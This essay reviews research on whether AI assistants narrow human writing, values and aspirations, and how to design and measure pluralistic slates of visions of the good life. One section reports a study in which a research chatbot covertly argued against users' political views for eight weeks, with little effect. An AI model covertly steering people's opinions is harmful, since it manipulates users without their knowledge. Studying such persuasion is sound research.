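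*Technohybridism* (2026) summarizes two earlier experiments, both from 2024, that found a similar loss of variety. Doshi and Hauser found that access to AI-generated ideas made individual stories seem more creative but also more alike. A writer can therefore benefit from an idea that leaves readers with less variety. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote with a post-trained model produced less varied content. *Technohybridism* notes that such studies usually cover single sessions or limited samples.

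*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that people who write with an AI assistant tend to stop searching their memories for ideas and start judging and developing the assistant's suggestions. An idea that the assistant never suggests is then less likely to get into the text, even if the writer would have thought of it alone.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review research on language, perspective and reasoning. They warn of a loop in which models make human writing less varied and later models learn from that writing. Their evidence is strongest for language, including signs that styles on Reddit and in scientific writing have become less varied. For perspectives, they rely partly on an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writers' opinions moved toward a slant the researchers had deliberately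 given an AI assistant, which makes it weaker evidence about ordinary use. Sourati and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has followed people for long enough to establish lasting effects on thought.

### Do people's values change?

The most direct evidence on values comes from *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), in which 200 American adults advised people facing real dilemmas, then filled in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's circle of values. Each did this three times. The second time, some discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The others read a fixed list of AI-generated considerations.

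The people who had a conversation put more weight on personal interests and less on their relations with others than those who read the list. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and came mainly from values such as achievement and power. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

All three models moved people in a similar direction, but the researchers detected no convergence in participants' values or advice. A group can move in one direction without becoming more uniform. With about 50 people in each condition, the study could also have missed a small convergence. Its results fit a brief shift toward individual goals better than a loss of variety.

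### Eight weeks of quiet argument

People use chatbots for months, so small effects could in theory add up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters and a chatbot built for the study. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against some participants' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

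The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point change was too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in the covert group never saw it do so, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. To estimate the effect on people who did receive the argument, the researchers divided the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who had heard it:

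0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This effect is still only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. The covert arguments were also much shorter. Participants also noticed something, since they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. But persuasion can last, as they found in an earlier part of the experiment, where they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version that presented social media favourably improved opinions of it by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and a difference of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

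These results make it less likely that a hidden preference for one kind of society could spread widely through conversations about recipes and spreadsheets. They are less informative about someone who asks for ten visions of 2100, because that person has raised the subject and will probably read the whole answer. That resembles the open conversation, except that the AI lists visions without arguing against the person's opinion. The experiment also measured support for a policy that every participant had heard described. An aspirational harm would be never thinking of a possibility at all, and asking people whether they agree with a policy can't detect that.

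### From narrow outputs to narrow aspirations

Researchers have shown that AI help can make people's writing more alike during short tasks. The idea that it permanently narrows what people hope for is still a hypothesis, and none of the experiments described here tested it directly. A direct test would randomly assign people to read a narrow range of visions, a broad range, or none, then ask them weeks later to describe a good life in their own words. Less varied answers from those who read the narrow range than from those who read nothing would support the hypothesis.

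The effect may be modest, because most people learn what to want from family, friends, religious communities and work. A girl in Jakarta who prays with her grandmother every day doesn't depend on a chatbot for her idea of a devout life. Models probably have more influence on subjects that people seldom discuss with anyone else, such as how a society might work when machines do most of the jobs.

A narrow range of visions can also do harm without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a city asks its residents to rank ten AI-written visions of its future, and all ten treat religion as a private matter. The results will show no support for a city organized around shared worship, even if a third of the residents would have ranked it first.

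## Should a slate mirror what people believe or cover what can reasonably be believed?

A slate for a city vote clearly shouldn't leave out a view that a third of residents hold, but it's harder to decide whether to include one that only one resident in a hundred holds. A slate can be designed for representativeness, matching how common each view is in a population, or for coverage, including as many views from a reference set as possible, however few people hold them. A slate with five or ten places often can't achieve both.

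### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to reflect disagreement:

- Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers to a question, either in one long reply or in a set of replies.
- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from whatever perspective someone names. Cultural prompting is an attempt at this.
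- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population would. If 8 percent of Ecuadorians described a good life as *buen vivir*, so would 8 percent of the model's answers.

Coverage resembles Overton pluralism, and representativeness resembles distributional pluralism, though less closely. A model that answers a thousand times can express a view held by 1 percent of people in ten of its answers, but a proportional slate with five places has to leave that view out. Steerable pluralism doesn't settle what belongs on a slate, since people can only ask for a perspective they already know about.

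In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) also ask whose views define success. The standard could be the views of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as women over 60. The choice matters because errors about subgroups can cancel out in the overall figure. Suppose 80 percent of older people and 20 percent of younger people want a devout society, and the two groups are the same size. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall figure of 50 percent right, even though it is badly wrong about both groups.

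Of the 70 works in the survey, 29 had a clear goal and used real people's views as the standard. Some counted more than once, so there were 38 entries, with 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and four for Overton. All four Overton entries used a general population. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible work that tested whether a model covers the views that people in a particular country or subgroup consider reasonable. They caution that their count describes only the works their search found.

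### Five places for six conceptions

Suppose a survey finds six conceptions of the good in a population, and a slate has five places. To mirror the population, an organizer could use the largest-remainder method, which some countries use to allocate seats in parliament. Each conception's exact entitlement is:

Entitlement = number of places × share of people

Each conception first gets as many places as the whole number in its entitlement. The leftover places then go to the conceptions with the largest fractions. To cover the conceptions instead, the organizer could give one place to each of the five largest conceptions.

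| Conception (invented shares) | Share | Entitlement | Mirroring | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual choice | 50% | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Duty to family | 25% | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Religious devotion | 12% | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| *Buen vivir* | 8% | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Release from craving | 4% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Solitary contemplation | 1% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The mirrored slate leaves 13 percent of people without their view, compared with 1 percent for the other slate. If the number of places is doubled to ten, the proportional allocation is 5, 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which still omits two of the six conceptions. A slate that aimed for coverage would include all six and have four places left over.

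The mirrored slate nevertheless scores better on total variation distance, a common measure of representativeness equal to half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. The mirrored slate is 18 percentage points from the population, and the coverage slate is 36. Wu and Bodhwani warn that this distance can be small even when a model leaves out an answer. In their example, people split 70, 20 and 10 percent among three answers, and a model gives those answers 70, 30 and 0 percent of the time. The distance is only 10 points, although the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

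Both allocations also depend on how the organizer counts views. If the organizer counts "individual choice" as two views held by 25 percent of people each, such as a life of achievement and a life of self-expression, both methods give one place to each of the five largest views and leave out 5 percent of people. Even though people's beliefs are the same, splitting the view makes the mirrored slate more inclusive and the coverage slate less inclusive.

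### The case for mirroring

One argument for mirroring appeals to fairness between people:

1. Every person's conception of the good has an equal claim to attention.
2. Conceptions get attention by having places on the slate.
3. A conception that 50 people share therefore has a claim to ten times as many places as one that five people share.

The entries on a slate don't vote, so the third step doesn't suit a slate as it would a parliament, where three members have three votes. A ballot paper names each candidate once, however popular, and the voters decide how much weight each one gets. Listing individual choice three times could even hurt its supporters by splitting their votes. The argument is stronger when there is no vote and officials read the slate as a picture of public opinion, because the number of places a view has then affects how much weight it gets.

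A second argument concerns democratic legitimacy. Whoever chooses the entries for a public decision has power over the result, and an organizer uses that power when they give a view held by 4 percent of people as much space as one held by 50 percent. Allocating space by how many people hold each view limits this power. But legitimacy also depends on how the slate was produced. Engelmann and Movva (2025), in *LLMs’ Pluralistic Compatibility*, distinguish pluralism in the process of developing a model from pluralism in the values it expresses. A model that correctly guessed a city's views without asking anyone would be pluralistic only in its values, and residents could fairly complain that they had taken no part.

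Mirroring also requires the organizer's judgment. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, point out that someone must first choose the population, which could be everyone on Earth, a local community or a group that has suffered exclusion. They add that inequality shapes what people believe, so copying the current distribution can reproduce old exclusions. For instance, if a government spent generations suppressing an Indigenous language, a survey might find few people who still hold the conception of the good that went with it. Sorensen and colleagues note that a model that matches a population will also repeat its harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

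### The case for coverage

The argument for coverage starts from a different purpose:

1. A slate should help people work out what they think.
2. People can't weigh a conception they have never met.
3. A first description of a new conception usually teaches a reader more than a second description of one already on the slate.
4. A conception can be worth considering even if few people hold it.
5. Each conception should therefore get one place before any gets two.

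The third premise has exceptions. Metz and van Niekerk disagree enough about ubuntu that a reader might learn more from both versions than from one of them and a minor variation on another view. History supports the fourth premise. Around 1785, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an argument for decriminalizing sex between men but didn't dare to publish it. A slate that mirrored British opinion at the time would have left out a view that most people in Britain now accept.

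A slate that mirrored survey answers would leave out conceptions that no respondent holds. Few people today live by the full teaching of the ancient philosopher Epicurus, who recommended quiet pleasures among friends and staying out of politics. Nobody has yet had to work out a good life for people who live for centuries or whose labour no one needs. There is good reason to include such ideas in a slate about 2100, because the people who will live then can't answer a survey now.

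Showing five conceptions side by side risks false balance, because readers may assume that they are equally common or equally well supported. Sorensen and colleagues suggest giving the support for each answer alongside it. On a slate, this could mean printing "about 4 percent of people surveyed" next to an entry, if a real survey exists.

A slate that covers many views can also leave out the disagreement between them. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism requires more than a range of outputs, because people who deliberate need to see where values conflict. Ratto and colleagues object that lists separate views from the social positions of the people who hold them. In a hospital, for example, a doctor, an administrator and a patients' advocate have different duties as well as different opinions. An entry on religious devotion could meet both objections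 by explaining what devotion requires of a parent or an employer, and why its adherents reject a life built on individual choice.

A deeper worry is that coverage gives more freedom to whoever decides what is worth considering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes a similar change in theories of political power. Early theories required people's actual consent, but by Kant's time philosophers asked only what people would rationally consent to, so that they could justify power that went against what people actually wanted. Whoever compiles a slate could likewise drop a popular view as unreasonable and add an unpopular one as worth considering.

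The right target depends on what the slate is for. Wu and Bodhwani note that a tool for estimating public opinion should preserve how common each view is, while a tool for deliberation may emphasize neglected views, provided its makers say so. Someone who asks a chatbot for ten visions of 2100 is usually exploring, so covering the range of reasonable views suits that request better. A report to a city council on what residents want should mirror the residents' views.

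### A middle course

Generative social choice, the method for condensing many people's opinions into a few statements, keeps proportionality but tries to make every place serve people well. Suppose there are 100 participants and five statements. In *Generative Social Choice*, Sara Fish and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. Find a statement that some group of 20 people would all rate highly, judging it by the lowest rating in the group.
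2. Add the statement to the slate and set aside the 20 people who like it most.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until the slate is full.

The procedure is designed to guarantee balanced justified representation. Each statement on the slate is assigned to 20 people. If any 20 people would all rate some possible statement at least 5 out of 6, for example, at least one of them must be assigned a statement they would rate that highly. But this ensures little for the group's other members, and the guarantee holds for certain only if the language model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. In tests, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale.

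Fish and colleagues tried the method in August 2024 on abortion policy. They collected written opinions from 100 US residents, generated five statements, and asked 100 different people to rate them. They then assigned 20 of these raters to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four people said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o instead read all the opinions and wrote five statements in a single step, the figure was 78, so the method's extra steps made only a modest difference.

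The experiment also shows that a small group can be left out. The largest neglected group the researchers found had five members, who gave the top rating to a statement from the simpler slate that called for a ban on abortion in all cases. The method worked as intended, since it would have taken a group of twenty to break the guarantee, but a slate designed for coverage would probably have included the complete ban.

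In the example with six conceptions, the 12 percent who favour religious devotion and the 8 percent who favour *buen vivir* are each too few to claim a statement. Together they are 20 percent, which is enough if one statement would please both groups. "People should live for something greater than themselves" might please both, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it about God or the land. Fish and colleagues try to avoid such vagueness by having each statement express a whole viewpoint, which works only if the people who share a statement agree on a lot.

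The 2025 follow-up, *Generative Social Choice*, extends a weaker form of the guarantee to imperfect predictions and lets statements vary in length within a total budget. A statement that takes up a fifth of the budget has to account for a fifth of the people. If 100 people share a budget of 1,000 words, a conception with eight supporters could get about 80 words. But an unfamiliar conception may need more explanation than a popular one.

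### What makes a view reasonable?

Coverage needs some limit, or a slate would have to include a society built on slavery. The best-known account of what is reasonable comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, reasonable citizens propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do too. They also accept that conscientious people will reach different answers about God and the best way to live, because the questions are so hard and people's experiences so different. Rawls calls these sources of disagreement the burdens of judgment. He hopes that free societies can therefore have reasonable pluralism, in which people hold conflicting doctrines that all support toleration and the essentials of democracy.

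This test depends on how a view treats people who reject it. A life of obedience to God passes if believers don't use the law to force it on others, and Rawls allows for reasonable forms of Catholicism, Islam and atheism. Sorensen and colleagues have a looser test. For them, an answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it, although developers may add restrictions such as safety rules. The two tests can disagree in both directions:

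| View | Rawls's test | Sorensen and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary religious devotion, with many supporters | Passes | Passes |
| A state that enforces one religion, with support from a third of people | Fails | Passes, unless an added restriction excludes it |
| Solitary contemplation, with support from one person in a thousand | Passes | Doubtful |

The last row is doubtful because it isn't clear what would count as evidence for a conception of the good. If popularity is the only criterion left, coverage becomes a crude form of mirroring. In the earlier example, a threshold of 5 percent would exclude solitary contemplation and release from craving. The result would be different in Thailand, where most people are Buddhist.

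Critics of Rawls suspect that his test reintroduces Western liberalism. He takes his basic ideas from the public political culture of a democratic society, above all that citizens are free and equal. According to Forst (2017), *Political Liberalism*, an otherwise sympathetic reading, doctrines fit only if they share the essentials of a liberal conception of justice, and "reasonable" is the word that "does most of the Kantian work". The political theorist Chantal Mouffe (1995) goes further and argues that theories like Rawls's erase antagonism, which she sees as the properly political question. On that view, calling opponents unreasonable is part of a political fight, and people who do it shouldn't present themselves as neutral.

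Ecuador's commitment to *buen vivir* lends the suspicion some support. A strict follower of Rawls might object to basing a constitution on one contested view of how to live, so the filter could reject a vision that a democratic country has adopted. *Reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political* adds that free reasoning also leads to disagreement about most political questions, so thoughtful people may disagree about which terms are fair.

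A good reply on Rawls's behalf is that he thinks uniting a society around the liberalism of Kant or Mill would require oppression, just as uniting it around a religion would. His test therefore does not support a slate on which every good life depends on individual choice, since such a slate would leave out many reasonable views.

Rawls also designed the test for a different purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that he applied public reason to constitutional essentials and basic justice, not to every political question. A common defence of it is that we fail to respect people if we coerce them for reasons they couldn't reasonably accept. A list of visions coerces nobody, so someone who wants to keep a theocracy off it needs another reason, such as the risk that readers will take inclusion as approval. Ratto and colleagues suggest that a system can treat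 harmful or oppressive views as risks or objections instead of giving them equal standing. A slate could do this by describing the theocracy in a note, including what would happen to people who left the faith.

### When wider values conflict with human rights

The hardest cases are views that are common in some countries but conflict with other people's rights. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) gave World Values Survey questions to five models, all now old. Three language models then judged by majority vote whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. On a sample of 150 answers, their verdicts matched human judgments 91 percent of the time.

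The models with less WEIRD values, BLOOM and Qwen, gave more culturally varied answers but also had more violations than GPT-4. For example, BLOOM agreed that a man who can't father children is not a real man. Zhou and colleagues conclude that representing more cultures increases the risk of repeating discriminatory beliefs.

Their figures support this less clearly than the summary suggests. The table gives the percentage of each model's answers that violated at least one article of the Universal Declaration or of three regional charters.

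| Model | Universal Declaration | Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| Qwen | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| BLOOM | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD of the five, did about as well as Qwen on the Universal Declaration. It had more violations than BLOOM, the least WEIRD model, under all three regional charters, though the gap for the African charter was tiny. GPT-3.5 also agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. Much of the apparent benefit of WEIRD values therefore comes from GPT-4, which may simply have been a better model with more careful post-training.

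Some of the violations were factual claims rather than moral opinions. When asked how often the authorities prevent opposition candidates from running for office, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often". The judges counted this as a violation of political rights, although reporting an abuse is different from endorsing it.

The conflict remains, because Zhou and colleagues found that people in less WEIRD countries were more likely to give the discriminatory answers too. A slate that mirrored those populations would have to include visions in which husbands supervise their wives. Leaving these visions out would misreport what people believe, but offering them as attractive options would ignore the women who would have to live in them. A description of public opinion should therefore include these views, but there is a strong reason to exclude them from a slate for a vote on a city's laws, since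 the winning vision could bind everyone.

A slate can exclude a husband's control over his wife without excluding the tradition he appeals to. A Confucian vision can keep devotion to parents, ritual and moral self-cultivation while treating daughters and sons as equals. But if a compiler picks the most liberal version of every tradition, the entries may again resemble one another. People who live by a tradition are better placed than the compiler to judge which version they would recognize as their own.

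## How can one tell whether a slate is diverse?

Reading a slate helps show whether it covers many conceptions of the good, but readers easily overlook a view they have never encountered, and they may disagree about whether ten visions contain ten conceptions or two. Researchers have therefore developed numerical scores. Some use only the slate's text. Others compare the slate with what people believe, which takes much more work but can reveal views the slate is missing.

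### Average distance and effective number

The simplest score is the average embedding distance between visions. For *n* visions, it is:

Average distance = sum of the distances between all pairs / number of pairs, where the number of pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) uses 16 points in a unit square to show how the average distance between pairs can mislead. Placing four points in each corner gives an average of 0.91, the highest possible value, while spreading the points evenly over the square gives only 0.71. A slate that repeats four extreme visions four times each could therefore score higher than one with 16 different visions.

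Ecologists have a better way to count. A forest with 97 oaks and one each of three other trees has four species, but in practice it is almost all oak. As Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, explain, ecologists describe such a population by its effective number of species, which is the exponential of its entropy. If *p* is each type's share of the slate, then:

Effective number = exp(−sum of p × log p)

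A slate with K equally common types has an effective number of K. Suppose that seven of ten visions describe a life of individual choice, and the other three describe duty to family, religious devotion and *buen vivir*. Then:

Effective number = exp(−0.7 × log 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 × log 0.1) ≈ exp(0.94) ≈ 2.6

The slate contains four types but is only as diverse as one with 2.6 equally common types. The table compares the two scores for several slates of ten visions, where the distance between two visions is 0 if they are the same type and 1 otherwise.

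| Types in the slate | Average distance | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| One type, ten times | 0 | 1 |
| Four types: 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.53 | 2.6 |
| Five types, twice each | 0.89 | 5 |
| Ten types, once each | 1 | 10 |

Going from five types to ten doubles the effective number but raises the average distance by only 0.11. Friedman and Dieng point out the same weakness, that average distance responds less and less as a collection becomes more diverse.

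To calculate an effective number, someone has to sort the visions into types. Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score avoids this by using similarities instead. It starts from a table of the similarity between every pair of visions, with 1 for identical and 0 for completely different. Dividing the table by *n* and treating it as a matrix gives *n* eigenvalues (λ), which add up to one and take the place of the shares:

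Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ × log λ)

For two visions with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the similarity is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, so the two visions count as about 1.4. Ten visions with a similarity of 0.8 between every pair count as about 2.4.

The Vendi score is more useful for comparing slates using the same embedding than for counting the conceptions in a slate. Ten visions with a pairwise similarity of 0.7, which was typical of answers with different ideas in Schaeffer and colleagues' test, have a score of about 3.2. A slate with ten real alternatives might thus appear to contain only three.

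*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces versions of the score that give rare items more or less weight. For the slate with counts of 7, 1, 1 and 1, the score ranges from nearly 4, when rare types count almost fully, to 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4, when only the most common type matters. The paper recommends a version sensitive to rare items for measuring diversity and the version that depends only on the most common type for detecting duplicates.

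None of these scores behaves perfectly. Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three conditions for a good measure:

- Increasing the distance between items, with nothing else changed, should raise the score.
- Replacing a duplicate with something new should raise it too.
- Small changes in distance should not make the score jump.

None of the existing measures they examined met all three conditions. In one of their examples, moving one of three points further from the other two lowered the Vendi score from 1.941 to 1.916. They constructed two measures that meet the conditions, but these take too long to compute for large collections. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) offers a newer measure for embeddings with the same conditions in mind. These defects are small compared with the problem of what an embedding represents.

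### New words, same conception

An embedding reflects a text's subject, setting and style as well as its view of the good life. Suppose one slate has three plainly written visions, one of individual choice, one of duty to parents and one of religious devotion, and the embeddings of each pair are 0.30 apart (the distances here are invented). Another slate describes individual choice three times, on an orbital colony, on a small farm and in a city of artists, and each pair is 0.45 apart. The second slate has the higher average distance and, if similarity is one minus distance, the higher Vendi score (about 2.3 compared with 1.9), even though it contains only one conception of the good. Rewriting one of its visions as a song would probably raise both measures further.

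Embeddings can also make opposite views look alike. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarity of 0.94 between the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the statement that he is not. A society whose members are free to leave their faith might seem almost identical to one whose members are not. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) cites other research in which ordinary embeddings represented negations and opposites poorly. In its own data from public deliberations, however, about 20 combinations of an embedding's numbers captured people's preferences fairly well. Embeddings may therefore contain information about values that ordinary distances obscure.

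Wright and colleagues avoid much of the problem by comparing claims. They split each answer into single claims and put two claims in the same group only if each implies the other. They then calculate the effective number of groups. Across 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, every one of 27 models had a lower effective number than a simple web search. GPT-5, the most diverse model, scored 2,621, and up to 40 pages from Google scored 3,110. (The paper describes GPT-5 as 18.6 percent less diverse, but that is how much higher the search scored. GPT-5's score was about 16 percent lower.)

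The method would at least separate the two statements about leaving a faith. But most of the claims in a vision of 2100 concern trains, houses and festivals, so a slate could contain hundreds of different claims and still rest on one idea of the good. To measure diversity in ideas of the good, someone would have to pick out the claims about what makes life go well and what people should give up for it.

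### Coverage and validity

A slate can also be very diverse without containing anything that people believe. Ten random sentences would have a high effective number, which is why Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality. For conceptions of the good, a natural check is a reference set of human views, which allows two further scores:

Coverage = reference conceptions that the slate includes / all reference conceptions

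Validity = conceptions in the slate that match the reference set / all conceptions in the slate

Suppose the reference set contains eight conceptions, and the slate has four types, three of which are in that set. Coverage is then 3/8 and validity is 3/4. A slate of ten copies of one popular view would have perfect validity but coverage of only 1/8.

An unmatched type might be incoherent, or it might be a worthwhile idea that nobody in the survey mentioned, such as the quiet life that Epicurus recommended. Low validity is therefore a reason to review the slate, but it doesn't by itself justify cutting an entry. The size of the slate also limits coverage. If the reference set has 25 conceptions and each entry matches only one, a slate of ten can't score above 40 percent.

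### Asking people whether an answer represents them

The best test of coverage so far relies on the people who hold each view. For OvertonBench, described in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2026), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity and balanced by political party. The 60 questions covered politics, religion, family, work and personal values. For each of three questions, participants:

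1. wrote a short statement of their own view;
2. rated answers from eight models, from 1 if the answer did not represent their view at all to 5 if it represented it fully;
3. voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

Software grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. This avoids the problem with embeddings, because people who word the same belief differently tend to agree with the same statements. A model's answer covered a viewpoint if that group rated it at least 4 on average. The main score was coverage, averaged over all questions.

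The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 the highest. An answer that satisfied exactly one group per question would have scored 0.169. Counting a viewpoint as covered when any of the eight models represented it raised the score to only 0.687, so nearly a third of the viewpoints were missing from all eight answers.

A weighted version of the score gives each viewpoint credit according to how many people hold it. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered the 61 percent who wanted stricter laws and the 5 percent with one mixed position would get:

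Unweighted coverage = 2/6 ≈ 0.33

Weighted coverage = 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66

The unweighted score suits a slate meant to cover reasonable views, while the weighted score gives more weight to more common views. A slate can have a high weighted score without mirroring the population, because one entry for the majority view adds as much to the score as five would.

Models averaged 0.48 on the weighted score, and all eight combined scored 0.768. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. This is surprising, because one would expect models to represent common opinions best. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more in large groups, whose members may share a view but disagree about whether an answer expresses it. A group average of 4 is also hard for a single reply to reach in several groups at once.

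Covering more views may not make an answer seem fairer. For 15 political questions, the researchers compared seven models' coverage with Americans' ratings of their neutrality from an earlier study. The correlation was −0.41. People can see a bland, centrist answer as neutral even when it leaves out most people's views, and they may see an answer that states several views plainly as biased if they dislike one of them. With only seven models, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance, but it is a good reason not to use perceived neutrality as a substitute for coverage.

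### Reaching the edges of human answers

People's answers to open questions don't always fall into neat groups. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, therefore treat every human answer as something a model may or may not reach. They embed a reference set of human answers and measure how far each one is from its 15th-nearest neighbour. The median of these distances becomes the radius of a neighbourhood around every answer. Two proportions follow:

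Coverage = human answers with at least one model answer within the radius / all human answers in the reference set

Validity = model answers within the radius of at least one human answer / all model answers

For example, suppose four people each suggest one use for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The model's answers match every human answer except the belt, so coverage is 3/4. The lash matches no human answer, so validity is 2/3.

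Yang and colleagues also calculated how well an equal number of other people cover the same reference set, because even people won't give every answer that others do. They tested five small open models at two temperatures on three tasks: listing uses for a rope, naming ten unrelated words and writing short Harry Potter stories.

| Task | Model coverage | Human coverage | Model validity | Human validity |
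|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated words | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Harry Potter stories | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The models' answers were slightly more likely than other people's to fall within the human range, but they covered at most about half as much of it. A reader who checked the answers one at a time would probably find nothing wrong.

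The shortfall was largest for unusual answers. On the rope task, the best combination of model and temperature covered 70 percent as many human answers as the other people did. Among the 30 percent of answers furthest from the rest, it covered only 41 percent as many. Yang and colleagues caution that an answer at the edge of an embedding doesn't necessarily come from a marginal group. If the pattern holds for visions of the good life, a slate is more likely to miss an unusual ideal, such as a hermit's, than a popular one.

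The combined answers from all ten settings reached only 79 to 89 percent of human coverage, even though there were ten times as many of them as in the human sample. Scores based on the model's answers alone, such as average distance, did not reliably predict coverage. The rank correlation between average distance and coverage across the ten settings ranged from 0.35 to 0.89, depending on the task and the embedding. The slate with the highest average distance may therefore cover less of what people think than another slate would.

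The method has the weaknesses of embeddings. To test how serious these are, the researchers had two people and two language models judge pairs of nearby answers. Among pairs that counted as covered, the judges found 77 percent clearly similar in use on the rope task. For the stories, only 52 percent of such pairs clearly shared a theme and 32 percent an event. A vision of a good society is more like a story than a use for a rope, so "covered" might often mean only that two visions sound alike. The story comparison is also imperfect because the models wrote complete stories on request, while the human texts came from a fan-fiction website.

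### Topics are easier to cover than perspectives

A slate can mention everything people care about and still leave out most of the ways they combine those things. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, found something similar in book reviews. They grouped the sentences of human reviews into topics, such as characters or pace, then grouped whole reviews by their mix of topics and called each group of reviews a perspective. Five models wrote reviews of the same books, sometimes in the role of invented people.

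When playing these roles, Google's Gemini 2.5 covered 97.9 percent of the topics but only 33.8 percent of the perspectives. A separate set of human reviews covered 97.6 percent of the perspectives. Majer and colleagues call the models' diversity "merely performative". Of the five models tested, GPT-4.1 covered the fewest topics (65.5 percent) but the most perspectives (50.4 percent). Topic coverage was therefore a poor guide to which model best reproduced the range of whole reviews.

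That conclusion may be too strong. Each book had only five perspectives, and they reflected the topics reviewers discussed more than their opinions. Two reviewers could discuss the same topics even if one loved the book and the other hated it. The distinction still matters for conceptions of the good. Ten visions might all mention family, faith, nature and freedom, and all treat faith as a private comfort that people are free to drop. That slate would get full marks on a checklist of topics, even though it contains no life devoted to God.

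*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller unit, the individual opinion. Its method, PluralEval, splits comments from about 1,200 Reddit discussions into separate opinions, merges duplicates, and has a language model judge which opinions an answer contains. The discussions concern economics, politics and whether someone behaved badly in a personal dispute. When users revealed their own beliefs, models covered fewer opposing opinions. Someone who mentions being an atheist before asking for ten visions might therefore get a slate with fewer religious visions, so a fair test should include requests from people with different stated beliefs.

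### Can a model do the judging?

Asking people to rate every slate is slow and expensive, so researchers often try to replace them with a language model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each participant's written view and ratings of other answers, then had it predict how well the participant would think an answer represented them. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.70 from using the average of the person's other ratings.

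The researchers also report a rank correlation of 0.88 between coverage scores based on human ratings and scores based on Gemini's predictions. This is weaker support for automatic judging than it appears, because they replaced only one model's human ratings at a time, so the other seven scores in each comparison still came from people. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. Gemini's predictions put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, whereas people's ratings put it seventh.

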